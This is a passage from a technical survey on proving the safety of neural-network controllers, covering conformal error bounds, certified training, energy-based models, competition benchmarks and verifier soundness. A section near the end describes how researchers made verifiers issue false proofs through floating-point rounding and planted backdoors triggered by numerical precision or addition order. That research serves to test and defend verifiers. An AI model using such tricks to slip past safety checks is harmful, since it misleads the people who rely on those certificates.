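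A failure rate is hard to combine with the invariant-ball argument, which relies on ε at every step. If the bound failed independently with probability 0.001 at each step, a 1,000-step run would have a 37% chance of no failures. Scoring each run by its largest error avoids this problem, but the guarantee then covers only runs no longer than the recorded ones. Srinivasan and colleagues calibrate each step separately and add up the failure probabilities, so a ten-step plan with a total allowed failure probability of 5% allows 0.5% per step.

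### Models fitted to contain the measurements

An engineer can widen the model until its reachable sets contain everything measured, instead of bounding the error of each prediction. According to *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025), Althoff and Dolan introduced this idea, known as reachset conformance, in 2012. The enclosure rule then applies to the widened model. For an autonomous vehicle, *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) states that the real vehicle is safe if the conformant model's reachable set never meets the unsafe set, such as the area that other traffic can reach.

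Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, keep the original model and add uncertainty to its starting state, inputs, disturbances and sensor readings. A linear program computes a scaling factor for each added direction of uncertainty, making the reachable sets as small as possible while still containing every measurement. The model must be twice differentiable, which excludes ReLU networks but allows tanh networks.

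Data can establish conformance only for the recorded runs. For a new run, the probability that the sets contain it is, on average, at least

1 − d/(n + 1),

where d is the number of scaling factors and n the number of recorded runs. The runs must be independent and come from the same distribution as later use. For a simulated pendulum 5% longer than its model, d was 5, so 500 runs give an average of at least 99%. They also give at least 95% with a confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁶. Raising the 95% to 98% at the same confidence would take about 1,160 runs.

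Lützow and colleagues also used measurements from a six-jointed KUKA industrial robot. With seven factors and 200 half-second recordings, the formula gives a guaranteed coverage of 96.5%, and the sets contained about 98% of unseen recordings. Using a separate factor for every input would have required at least 24 factors and lowered the guarantee to 88% or less, so the engineer has to decide in advance where uncertainty is likely to enter.

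Reachable sets computed separately for each step do not show which states at one step lead to which states at the next. Suppose a random push moves a pendulum to a or to −a, where it stays. The sets for steps 1 and 2 each contain both positions, so they also allow a jump from a to −a. This extra jump is harmless if the pendulum only has to avoid a fixed region, but it matters if the requirement concerns the order of events. In the simulated pendulum test, models fitted to separate steps reproduced none of the unseen trajectories as a whole, while models fitted to entire trajectories reproduced 98% of them with sets of nearly the same size.

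### Why a new controller can invalidate the bound

The main objection to statistical error bounds is that the controller determines which states the machine visits. Suppose the real loop is x⁺ = 0.4x + 0.1x³ and the learned model lacks the cubic term. If a cautious controller keeps the state within 0.5 of zero, the model errors in the data are at most 0.0125. At 3, however, the model error is 2.7, so the real loop moves from 3 to 3.9, outside the interval [−3, 3]. An engineer who used 0.0125 as the error bound for the whole interval would wrongly conclude that the transfer condition holds, since 0.4 × 3 + 0.0125 is far below 3.

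A Lipschitz bound valid across the whole interval would have prevented this mistake, because it covers every controller that keeps the machine within the region and the range of actions for which the bound holds. Conformal bounds and fitted models describe only runs like those in the data. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) calls the change a covariate shift, meaning that the errors at any given state follow the same distribution as before, but the new controller visits different states.

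Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that designing a controller around the error bound is circular, because the controller depends on the bound and the errors depend on the controller. They give an example in which the method fails because of this. The model is ẋ = u, but the real plant is ẋ = −(1 + x)u, so every command moves the state opposite to the direction the model predicts. The state starts between 0 and 1 and must not become negative. The calibration data come from the constant command u = −0.3, which is safe because it raises x in the real plant. Over two seconds, 90% of these runs have a model error of at most 1.34.

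A controller that allows for an error of 1.34 then commands a strong push upwards, which drives the real state down through zero. In every run, the model error starts above 2.5 and the system becomes unsafe. The example is contrived, since anyone would notice a model with the wrong sign, but it proves that an error bound calibrated under one controller is not guaranteed to hold under another.

Their maze test is less extreme. A simulated robot steers between 17 round obstacles, and the model is least accurate close to them. The target was a bound that holds in 90% of runs. A bound calibrated once, before the controller changed, held in only 66.8%. Recalibrating after every change, but without allowing for the next change, produced a bound that held in 87.2%. The robot still never hit an obstacle with either method, because the controller had enough safety margin.

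### Keeping the error bound valid

The most direct solution is to keep the system in states that the data cover. The transfer condition already ensures this if the bound ε holds throughout the ball. The data must also cover the controller's actions. In the running example, samples with actions between −0.5 and 0.5 cover the controller u = −0.5x on [−1, 1], but not u = −0.9x, which the model predicts would bring the state to zero in one step.

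Even when a planned path lies inside the data region, the machine must stay close to it. On the two-variable system of Knuth and colleagues, the worst deviation from plans that stayed in the trusted region averaged 0.099 with feedback and 12.84 without it. The deviation was larger without feedback because small errors carried the state out of the region.

For plans that leave the data for a while, Srinivasan and colleagues give each recorded error a weight that shrinks with its distance from the planned state and action. The bound then holds with probability at least

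1 − α − Σ wᵢdᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of recorded error i after scaling, and dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of errors changes if error i and the new error swap places. The dᵢ depend on the unknown plant, so the formula explains how coverage declines without giving the engineer a number. Far from all data, the method at least fails visibly. With α = 0.1, the unscaled weights, each at most 1, must add up to at least 9, or the error bound becomes infinite. In simulations of a car and a 12-variable quadcopter, the method was safer than using a fixed bound.

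A monitor can instead check for unfamiliar situations while the machine runs. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) does this for a simulated car. The car's dynamics are known, and a learned ensemble of neural networks predicts how pedestrians will move. If the networks' predictions disagree by more than a calibrated threshold, the car ignores them and avoids every place a pedestrian could reach at an assumed top speed.

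In Contreras and colleagues' tests, the car avoided all collisions, even when the pedestrian ran straight at it. However, the calibration limits only the rate of false alarms, which was 4.4% against a target of 4%. The networks are not guaranteed to disagree in every unfamiliar situation, and a missed alarm is more dangerous than a false one. The method also needs a fallback that is safe without the learned model. For a pedestrian, the fallback can assume a top walking speed, but an aircraft with unknown dynamics may have no such simple fallback.

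The third reply is to recalibrate in rounds and limit how much the controller changes each time. After each round, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues compute the new calibrated error q and choose the next margin r so that

r ≥ q + c·|r − r_old|.

The last term bounds how much the model error can grow when the controller changes. In the maze, with c = 0.3, the margin fell from about 2.75 to 2.38 within about two rounds, and the bound held in 99.8% of runs. But c depends on Lipschitz constants of the plant, the model and the controller, and the value its formula gives grows exponentially with the length of the run. The method therefore needs either knowledge of the plant that conformal prediction doesn't otherwise require, or another estimate from data. Each round also requires a new set of runs (200 in the maze), and the first controller has no safety guarantee.

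The circularity disappears if the engineer finishes the controller before collecting the calibration data. Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, train a network to steer a simulated car through a sequence of safe sets, assuming a known limit on disturbances. They then use conformal prediction to test the trained controller without changing it. This gives a statistical guarantee for that controller under the test conditions, and any retraining requires new test runs.

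## Training networks so that the bounds can be proved

The methods described so far take the network as given and use more computing time when quickly computed bounds fail. An engineer can instead change the training so that these bounds are enough to prove the finished network safe.

### One function, three networks

The controller in the running example has two ReLU neurons that add up to u = −0.5x, but separate interval bounds do not capture this and give [−1.4, 1.4] for the next state. If the engineer writes the controller as a single linear layer instead, a program can merge it with the plant term before computing bounds, to get 0.9x − 0.5x = 0.4x. Interval bounds then give the exact range, [−0.4, 0.4].

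A network can also keep a ReLU and still be easy to bound. On [−1, 1], the controller

u = −0.5·ReLU(x + 1) + 0.5

also equals −0.5x, because x + 1 is never negative there. Its only neuron is always active, so linear relaxation and zonotopes handle it without error. No test on [−1, 1] could tell the three controllers apart. Ordinary training measures only behaviour, so it has no term that favours the provable versions.

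### Adding the bound to the loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the network performs. Certified training also reduces the amount by which a computed bound misses the safety requirement. Li and colleagues explain that this works with linear relaxation because the program computes the bound using matrix multiplication and similar operations, which also let it compute how the bound changes with each weight. Gradient descent can then adjust the weights until the bound meets the requirement.

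The choice of bound affects the controller that comes out. Suppose training can change the gain a in

u = −a·ReLU(x) + a·ReLU(−x),

which starts at 0.5. The true loop is x⁺ = (0.9 − a)x. Separate intervals bound the next state by 0.9 + a, so the loss for the safe set [−1, 1] is max(0, 0.9 + a − 1). This is 0.4 at the start, and gradient descent removes it by lowering a to 0.1. The proof now succeeds, but the loop has become x⁺ = 0.8x, which removes 20% of the error per step instead of 60%. Training has weakened the controller to compensate for a poor bound.

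Training with zonotopes pushes the gain in the opposite direction. The zonotope bound is 0.9 − 0.5a for gains up to 0.9, so a higher gain gives a smaller enclosure. At a = 0.5 the bound is 0.65 and the loss is already zero. If the engineer asked for a radius of 0.5, which intervals could not meet at any gain, training with zonotopes would raise the gain to 0.8.

Splitting the input set also removes the bad incentive. On [0, 1], intervals place the next state in [−a, 0.9], which is safe for every gain up to 1. In *Failing with Grace*, Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021) use splitting to train a controller for a polygonal robot that moves among obstacles. They first fit the network to recorded safe trajectories. Then they divide the robot's states into cells, enclose the next states from each cell with intervals, and add to the loss the overlap between these enclosures and the unsafe states.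 After each round of retraining, they split or merge cells according to the remaining overlap.

If some overlap remains, safety is still unproved, but the engineer knows which cells cause the overlap and has a worst-case limit on the violation from each. This is more useful than a result of "unknown" because the engineer can exclude those cells or slow the robot down near them.

### Training on sets instead of points

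Certified training normally computes the gradient from only the worst output in each enclosure. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, argue that this discards most of the information in the set. Their method passes a zonotope of inputs through the network and computes a gradient for every point in the output set. One part of the loss moves the output set towards the correct answer, and another shrinks it by pulling its points towards the centre.

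Small sets help because a narrower set in one layer leads to smaller relaxation errors in the next. Koller and colleagues aim for networks whose bounds a fast verifier can prove without any splitting. They developed their method for classifiers, where it makes sense to want an output that hardly changes when the input does.

A controller has to respond to its input, so training can shrink its output set too much. In the running example, the zonotope of actions has radius 1.5a, which is smallest when a = 0 and the controller does nothing. The accuracy term in the loss has to counteract this. Shrinking the set of next states instead avoids the conflict, because that set gets smaller as the gain rises to 0.9.

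### Retraining on counterexamples

The older approach is counterexample-guided training. The program trains the network, searches for states that violate the requirement, adds them to the training data and trains again. When the search finds no more violations, a verifier tries to prove that the network meets the requirement.

This training corrects unsafe networks, and each round needs only ordinary evaluations of the network. It does not help when a network is safe but its bounds are loose. The original controller in the running example has no counterexamples in [−1, 1], so the training would leave it unchanged, and interval bounds would still fail to prove it safe. Li and colleagues add that the method typically needs a specially designed starting network.

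The two approaches work well together. No bound can prove a false property, so removing real violations early helps. Shi and colleagues include a counterexample search in their certified training for this reason.

### Training the controller and the Lyapunov function together

Shi and colleagues train the controller and its Lyapunov function V at the same time, so that each can adapt to the other. For a state x with next state x⁺, they define the violation as the smaller of two numbers:

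- ρ − V(x), which is positive only inside the region to be certified;
- the amount by which V(x⁺) exceeds (1 − κ)V(x), plus the distance by which x⁺ leaves the surrounding box.

The violation is positive only if x lies in the region and the Lyapunov condition fails there. The program starts with a coarse grid of boxes and computes an upper bound on the violation in each. If the bound is positive, the program cuts the box in half along whichever variable gives the lowest loss and adds both halves to the training data, so difficult parts of the state space get more boxes.

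Training can trivially reduce this loss to zero by making V at least ρ almost everywhere, since the region then shrinks to almost nothing and leaves hardly anything to prove. Shi and colleagues therefore sample random states and add a penalty whenever too few of them have V below ρ.

For the six-variable quadrotor, training took 1.5 hours and the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million. By the end, the bounds were tight enough to verify 95.6% of the boxes without further splitting, and α,β-CROWN verified the rest. Verification took 49 seconds when it started from the boxes produced in training and 144 seconds when it did not. Even the slower run was about 27 times faster than verifying the network that Yang and colleagues had trained on counterexamples. Most of the gain on this task therefore came from the networks themselves rather than from reusing the boxes. Li and colleagues report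 a smaller gain, a factor of five, for certified training on a planar quadrotor.

### The navigation task

ARCH-COMP 2026 includes a benchmark designed to measure how training affects what can be proved about a controller. A robot starts within 0.1 of the point (3, 3) in each coordinate. It must avoid a square obstacle and be within 0.5 of the origin in each coordinate after six seconds, or 30 control steps. Sasaki and colleagues compare two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning, which improves a controller by trial and error. The other was trained with a version that updates the weights using whole sets of states, following Koller and colleagues.

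| Tool | Standard controller | Robustly trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 411.6 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 134.9 s (640 pieces) | 22.5 s (25 pieces) |
| JuliaReach | Not proved | 7.6 s |
| immrax | No result | 32.6 s (225 pieces) |

CORA was about 180 times faster on the robustly trained controller, largely because it no longer had to split the starting set repeatedly. Koller, Ladner and Althoff also develop CORA, and their training method uses zonotopes, so one might suspect that it suits their own tool. The other results suggest a more general benefit. CROWN-Reach bounds networks differently and was still six times faster, and JuliaReach could prove only the robust controller. (The immrax result assumes that the controller reacts continuously.)

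This is still only one pair of networks on one task. The competition report does not compare how quickly or smoothly the two controllers drive the robot, so it does not show whether the robust controller lost any performance.

The double pendulum benchmark shows that a controller labelled "more robust" is not necessarily safer. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the benchmark's "less robust" controller safe, but its "more robust" controller violates the safety requirement. JuliaReach found that a pendulum starting with all four variables at 1.3 leaves the safe set within 18 control steps, or 0.36 seconds.

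The two controllers have to meet different requirements, so the result does not show that the more robust one is worse. The less robust controller has to keep every variable between −1.7 and 2 for one second, while the more robust one has to keep them between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds. From a starting value of 1.3, the upper margin is 0.7 for the less robust controller and 0.2 for the more robust one. A fair comparison would test both controllers against both requirements.

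### Building safety into a learned model

All of these methods still need a verifier at the end. Betteti, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2026), in *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks*, try to avoid that step by restricting the form of the network. Their network is a learned model of the plant that takes the action u as an external input.

The training data consist of inputs and measured outputs, and the plant's full state may be unknown. The model therefore has its own internal state z, called the latent state, and a decoder that converts z into a predicted output. The engineer specifies a set of safe outputs, but the matching set of latent states is unknown before training because training determines what z represents. The goal is to find a set C of latent states such that every state in C decodes to a safe output and no trajectory leaves C while the size of the input is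 at most ρ.

The latent state follows the equation

ż = (J − R)∇H + Gu,

where H is a learned energy function and ∇H is its gradient. The matrix J moves the state without changing its energy, R removes energy, and G determines how the input acts. Training can change all of them, but the program always constructs J so that Jᵀ = −J, and R so that it can never add energy. The energy balance is then

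dH/dt = −∇HᵀR∇H + ∇HᵀGu.

J drops out because qᵀJq = 0 for every vector q. The dissipation is d = ∇HᵀR∇H, and the input exposure is e = ‖Gᵀ∇H‖. An input of size ‖u‖ adds energy at a rate of at most e‖u‖, so the energy cannot rise if ‖u‖ ≤ d/e.

Now let C be the region around a minimum of H in which the energy stays below a chosen level. This region is bounded, because H contains the term ½‖z‖² and its other terms grow more slowly. A trajectory can leave C only if its energy rises through the chosen level, so only the boundary matters:

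ρ = the smallest value of d/e on the boundary of C.

Points with e = 0 set no limit. In effect, the energy function supplies its own barrier function.

For example, let H = z²/2, R = 0.5 and G = 1, which gives ż = −0.5z + u. On the boundary of [−1, 1], d = 0.5 and e = 1, so ρ = 0.5. At z = 1, an input of up to 0.5 cannot push the state outwards.

The energy function can have several valleys, so the model can represent a machine with several resting positions. The gradient is zero at the pass between two valleys. As the boundary approaches the pass, d shrinks with the square of the gradient but e shrinks only in proportion to the gradient, so ρ falls to zero. ρ rises again once C is large enough to include both valleys.

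This approach could make controllers much easier to verify, because any controller whose actions are clipped to size ρ would keep the model inside C, however the controller works internally. The usefulness of the guarantee depends on how large ρ is.

### Results for the energy-based model

Betteti and colleagues compare their model with an earlier energy-based network and with published results. The errors below are in each benchmark's own units. The radii are relative to the recorded inputs, so for a system with one input, a radius of 1 equals the root-mean-square input in the validation data.

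| System | Error | Error of comparison models | Radius ρ | Radius of earlier energy-based network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator | 0.048 | 0.254 | 0.4 | 0.0005 |
| Three-link pendulum | 0.014 | 0.051 to 0.276 | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| Nano-drone, 0.5 s ahead | 12.5 | 13.7 | 0.06 | No result |
| Nano-drone, 5 s ahead | 369 | 1,364 | 0.06 | No result |

The errors for the pendulum's comparison models are given as a range because the paper reports conflicting values. The new model has a lower error than any of these models.

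The predictions are impressive, especially for the drone, which has 12 state variables. The models were trained on half-second pieces of flight and then tested on predictions ten times as long. In one example, the predictions of an unrestricted network left the safe region after about two seconds, while those of the energy-based model stayed inside. Part of the advantage may come from size, as the energy-based model has 43,738 parameters and the unrestricted network has 18,508.

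The radii are much weaker evidence. The formula for ρ requires the smallest value of d/e over the whole boundary, but Betteti and colleagues compute it only at sampled boundary points. A sample can miss the worst point, so the reported radius can be too large but never too small. They acknowledge that the radii are numerical estimates, not an exhaustive proof. For the three-link pendulum, too few search rays located the boundary to draw it. To certify the radii, a verifier would have to bound d/e over the entire boundary, which is the step the design was meant to avoid.

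The Duffing result also needs a closer look. This oscillator is a mass that can settle in either of two valleys, and its true equations are

q̇ = p,  ṗ = q − q³ − 0.4p + u,

where q is position and p is velocity. Friction removes energy at a rate of 0.4p², and the input adds at most |p|·|u|, so d/e = 0.4|p|. This ratio approaches zero wherever the mass is about to turn around. If H is the physical energy, then ρ is zero at every energy level, and the earlier network's radius of 0.0005 is close to the right answer. The new model's radius of 0.4 must come from a learned energy or damping that differs from the physical one, or from the sampling. A different energy function could be legitimate. Extra damping would be a problem, because the certificate would then rely on friction that the real oscillator lacks.

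For the drone, the radius is also small in practical terms. With four rotor speeds as inputs, the root-mean-square size of a recorded input is 2 in the rescaled units, so a radius of 0.06 covers only inputs up to about 3% of that size. The predicted flights stayed inside the region, but the certificate does not explain why, since it does not cover inputs as large as those recorded. The energy level is not directly linked to a physical limit either, because Betteti and colleagues set it so that 99% of the validation states lay inside the region.

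### The cost in accuracy and training time

Betteti and colleagues conclude that their restrictions impose no systematic trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Their results support this for the oscillator and the pendulum, but less clearly elsewhere. On two standard benchmarks, an electronic circuit and a pair of electric drives, their errors were 44% and 19% higher than the lowest published errors.

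The energy-based model lost most clearly on a type of drone flight that the training data did not include. In the original half-second prediction task, its four error measures were between 1.03 and 2.9 times the published reference values. Over five seconds, the energy-based model did better, because its errors levelled off while the unrestricted network's predictions became unstable. An engineer who corrects the prediction with fresh measurements every half second might reasonably prefer the unrestricted network, but the energy-based model is better for a long simulation without corrections.

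There is little evidence on this trade-off for controllers. Shi and colleagues obtained larger certified regions as well as faster proofs, but neither result measures how much effort the controller uses or how smoothly it moves the machine. The gain example above suggests that the loss of performance depends on the bounds used in training, and Koller and colleagues likewise attribute poor performance after interval-based training to large approximation errors.

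Training a network so that its bounds can be proved usually takes longer. Energy-based models need more training time and more careful tuning than unrestricted networks, although the pendulum model trained in about a twentieth of the time of an alternative with built-in dissipation. Certified training took between 1.7 minutes and 2 hours on the tasks of Shi and colleagues, often longer than the counterexample-guided method. On their hardest task, the quadrotor with lidar, training took 2 hours, but training and verification together took less than a third of the time that verification alone had taken for the earlier network.

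## Judging whether a certificate can be relied on

A customer or safety official who receives a certificate rarely has time to repeat the proof, but can compare its assumptions with the machine. Manganaris and colleagues point out that asking a system to behave "as desired" is ambiguous until someone chooses a formal model and writes a formal requirement. The reader should therefore start with the exact statement that the tool proved.

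### The input set and the query

The certificate for the running example covers starting states in [−1, 1]. If the machine starts at 1.2, the certificate gives no guarantee, and the starting state will be recorded in the log. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.05, the proof also has to cover network inputs up to 1.05. A results table can list a controller as "verified" when the proof covers only a smaller set of starting states, as with CORA's CartPole result.

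The query may contain a mistake. The query in the fourth section is satisfied by a next state below −1 or above 1. If an engineer types "and" instead of "or", no number can meet both conditions, so the verifier returns "unsat" for every network, including unsafe ones. Contradictory limits on the input have the same effect.

Two quick tests expose these mistakes. The first is to delete the output condition. The verifier should then return "sat", because the input set contains at least one point. The second is to restore the condition and substitute a controller known to be unsafe, such as u = 0.5x. The verifier should then return a counterexample, and if it reports that the controller is safe, the query is wrong.

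### The model

The certificate should identify the exact network file, for instance by a cryptographic fingerprint, because any retraining after the proof produces a different controller. It should also state any processing between the network and the plant. In the TORA benchmark of Sasaki and colleagues, the plant receives f(x) − 10, where f(x) is the ReLU network's output, so a proof that left out the subtraction would apply to a different control loop.

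Some models leave out things that people or the environment could do. In VerticalCAS, another benchmark in the same competition, a controller advises a pilot once a second to climb, descend or do nothing. After five of the nine possible advisories, the pilot may choose among three accelerations, and the requirement must hold whichever one the pilot chooses. No tool that reported results handled all the choices at once. The CORA and CROWN-Reach analyses instead assumed either that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or that the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder.

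| Initial climb rate (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Acceleration towards the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| −22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| −25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| −28.5 | Violated | Violated |

At −22.5, the system is safe only if the pilot cooperates. The JuliaReach team analyzed only the middle acceleration, so its proof for −22.5 does not meet the written requirement. The proofs for −19.5 also fall slightly short, because the acceleration that looks worst in one second can lead to different advice in the next.

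In the unicycle benchmark, an unknown disturbance of up to 0.0001 acts on the vehicle's speed. JuliaReach's team modelled it as a constant of unknown size, so their proof does not cover a disturbance that changes during the run. This omission probably matters little for such a small disturbance, but it could matter a great deal for a gusting wind.

When the plant model comes from data, the certificate also needs a bound on the model's error. For any model, if a recorded step starts inside the input set and ends outside the enclosure by more than the sensor error, at least one assumption behind the certificate is false. The recording alone does not show which one.

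### The horizon and the timing

A certificate's reliability depends partly on whether the proof covers only a limited period or, through an invariant set, all later times. The requirement may also apply to only part of the period. For example, JuliaReach's proof for the unicycle shows that the vehicle is in its goal region at exactly 10 seconds. In simulations, the vehicle reaches the goal only at the last moment, so it may well be outside the region at 9.9 seconds, and the proof does not establish whether it stays there after 10 seconds. If a proof covers too short a period, the machine can behave well during that period and then drift out of the safe set.

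Timing errors are harder to notice because the equations look right. In the single pendulum benchmark, the controller acts every 0.05 seconds and holds its torque constant in between. The pendulum starts between 1.0 and 1.175 radians from upright and must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved this, in 0.6 to 4.1 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously. With continuous control, a pendulum that starts at the upper corner of the starting set is still outside the safe range after 0.5 seconds, so the requirement fails.

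Both answers are right because they concern different loops. The faster controller fails, probably because a held torque lags behind the motion, so the controller starts to brake later and the pendulum arrives sooner.

Delay more often does harm. Suppose that the controller in the running example is u = −1.2x, so the loop is x⁺ = −0.3x and every interval around zero is invariant. If the computer needs a full step to calculate the action, the plant receives an action based on the previous state:

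x⁺ = 0.9x − 1.2x_previous

If the state has been resting at 1, the next two states are −0.3 and −1.47, and the swings then grow by about 10% per step on average. The proof is correct for a computer that responds at once. An engineer would see oscillations that the enclosures do not allow, and could find the cause by comparing the time stamps of measurements and commands.

### Rounding in the deployed network

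Most proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but a computer runs it in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of digits. Single precision, the usual format for networks, keeps 24 binary digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 8 apart, and the computer rounds any value in between to one of them.

In the running example, this can switch a controller off. Take

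u = −0.5·ReLU(x + 100,000,000) + 50,000,000.

For x in [−1, 1] the neuron is always active, so in real arithmetic u = −0.5x, which even a simple verifier can prove. In single precision, x + 100,000,000 rounds to 100,000,000 for every such x, so the action is always zero. With the plant 1.2x + u, the proof would apply to the stable loop x⁺ = 0.7x, but the machine would run the unstable loop x⁺ = 1.2x.

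*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) distinguishes rounding in the network from rounding in the verifier's calculations. A verifier can avoid errors of its own by using exact fractions, or by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, but neither precaution accounts for rounding in the deployed network. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV assume real arithmetic for both the network and the verifier's calculations.

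For an ordinary controller, the remedy is an extra term in the safety margin. If rounding can move the next state by at most ρ, then ρ joins the model error ε in the condition from the seventh section:

sup‖g(x)‖ + ε + ρ ≤ r.

The original running example has a margin of 0.6. Its controller has ρ = 0, because computers store the weights 1 and 0.5 exactly and halving a number of ordinary size causes no rounding. Rounding matters when the margin is tiny, as in Lyapunov conditions close to the equilibrium, or when the network contains very large numbers that cancel.

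### Attacks on verified networks

Researchers have shown that these floating-point errors can invalidate published guarantees, although all of the attacks below target image classifiers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no small change would alter its class. They then used MIPVerify to find the permitted image closest to changing class, and randomly adjusted that image's pixels by up to 0.0000002.

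In a test of 64 images on five versions of the software that runs the network, 82 of the 320 cases produced an image that the proof had ruled out. The fastest convolution method for graphics processors also had the largest rounding errors, and it accounted for 32 of the 82. The weights were the same throughout, so a certificate needs to name the software that runs the network as well as the network.

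CROWN issued no false proofs under this attack because its bounds were too loose to prove any of the dimmed images robust. But when Jia and Rinard also chose the weights, they got CROWN to issue false proofs too. They also reject the fix of proving a property for a radius of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because the rounding error is not guaranteed to be smaller than the difference.

Murray tested whether loose bounds protect honestly trained networks from false certificates. The test used a certifier based on Lipschitz constants, which Tobler and colleagues had formally verified and which calculates with exact fractions. False certificates existed for three ordinary networks, but only for input changes of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. A search among ordinary 8-bit images found none at the radii people use in practice.

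The result changed when Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect at the output, which made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The network for handwritten digits still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images. The search refuted 24 of these certificates. It refuted 204 for a similarly altered network that classifies clothing and 370 for one that classifies small colour photographs.

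Murray's own certifier adds a bound on the rounding error and rejects all of these false certificates. On the unaltered digit network, the share of images both certified and correctly classified falls only from 95.4% to 95.3%. On the photographs, where the bounds were already loose, it falls from 36.0% to 27.5%. Both of the lower figures depend on measurements from a more precise run of the network, which tighten the error bound. In half precision, which keeps 11 binary digits, the certifier cannot certify anything.

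The order of additions can also change the result. In double precision, evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can change with the hardware, the software or the number of inputs processed together. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with a neuron that detects such differences and switches on harmful behaviour. On a graphics processor, one network classified 98.11% of digits correctly when it received ten images at a time, but 0.11% when it received one.

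Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier configurations, including versions of β-CROWN and DeepPoly, on networks with backdoors triggered by numerical precision or by the order of addition. Every configuration missed the precision backdoor and the hardest of the three order backdoors. Careful interval arithmetic does not solve the problem if the verifier adds the numbers in a different order from the deployed network. Szász and colleagues expect bound propagation to be reliable if the deployed network always uses the same order and precision, and the verifier uses them too.

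A company that certifies its own small controller, with ordinary weights and a comfortable margin, is at little risk from these attacks. An authority that receives weights from a vendor is more exposed, because the vendor could supply an altered network. The authority should at least check for very large weights and biases, and run the certified inputs on the hardware that the controller will use in operation.

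### Counterexamples close to the limit

Rounding also makes it harder to decide whether a counterexample is real. Earlier editions of the verification competition accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by no more than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem, so that one tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly found a counterexample to the relaxed one.

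The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input in a fixed software environment. If the output violates the requirement exactly, the counterexample counts in full and the organisers can penalise tools that returned a proof. If the output misses the violation by up to 0.0001, they put the answer in a separate class, where it earns full points but does not count against other tools.

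Suppose the safe output set in the running example is [−0.4, 0.4]. The property is true, since x = 1 gives exactly 0.4, which is still in the set. With the output tolerance, x = 1 would fall into the separate class, because 0.4 is within 0.0001 of a violation. If the rules also relaxed the input, a tool could submit x = 1.0001, which gives 0.40004 and is outside the safe set. Readers of a certificate do best to treat a counterexample in the separate class as a warning that the margin is too small to absorb rounding error.

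Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference run also uses floating point, so another computer could still classify a borderline case differently.

### Errors in the verifier

A verifier is a large program and can contain ordinary bugs. The most dangerous bugs produce false proofs, because a false proof looks like a true one. Competitions mostly detect false proofs when another tool finds a counterexample, and this check fails on hard cases that only one tool can solve. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every query in a benchmark of vision transformers, and the organisers later found the results unsound.

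The planted counterexamples of Zhou and colleagues, described in the first section, test for this directly, because any "proof" of a property with a known counterexample must be wrong. α,β-CROWN returned ten such proofs with its default way of splitting on neurons, and NeuralSAT also returned ten. All of them involved networks with average pooling, which replaces neighbouring values with their mean. The 2023 version of Marabou returned 29, on vision transformers and on one network with tanh neurons. No tool gave a false proof for a plain fully connected ReLU network, the usual form of a small controller.

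α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same bug because both use the library auto_LiRPA. Its code was written on the assumption that pooling windows never overlap, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when they did. Its developers have fixed the bug, but agreement between two tools is weak evidence if they rely on the same code. CROWN-Reach and SuperSimple also use auto_LiRPA, so a buyer who wants a second opinion on a result from α,β-CROWN should choose an independently developed tool, such as PyRAT.

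The competition now includes problems with known answers. Kaulen and colleagues note that every query in the 2025 version of SoundnessBench has a counterexample, so an "unsat" answer probably means a bug. A test set in which every answer is "sat" cannot catch a tool that invents counterexamples, and a developer who knows the pattern could make the tool never answer "unsat". The benchmark of logical formulas from the fourth section has both kinds of answer, with 50 formulas that have a solution and 50 that do not.

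In the main track of 2026, eight of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample. The counts ranged from one each for α,β-CROWN and CORA to 955 for Agate, a new tool. NeuralSAT had 94. These totals include both false proofs and badly reported counterexamples, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean that a tool produced many false proofs. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

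### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier can instead output a proof that a much simpler program can check. In the running example, the proof that x⁺ never exceeds 1 could consist of two cases. If x lies in [0, 1], then h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so x⁺ = 0.4x ≤ 0.4. If x lies in [−1, 0], then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −x, so x⁺ = 0.4x ≤ 0. The checker must confirm that the cases cover [−1, 1] and that the arithmetic in each is right, regardless of how the verifier chose the split.

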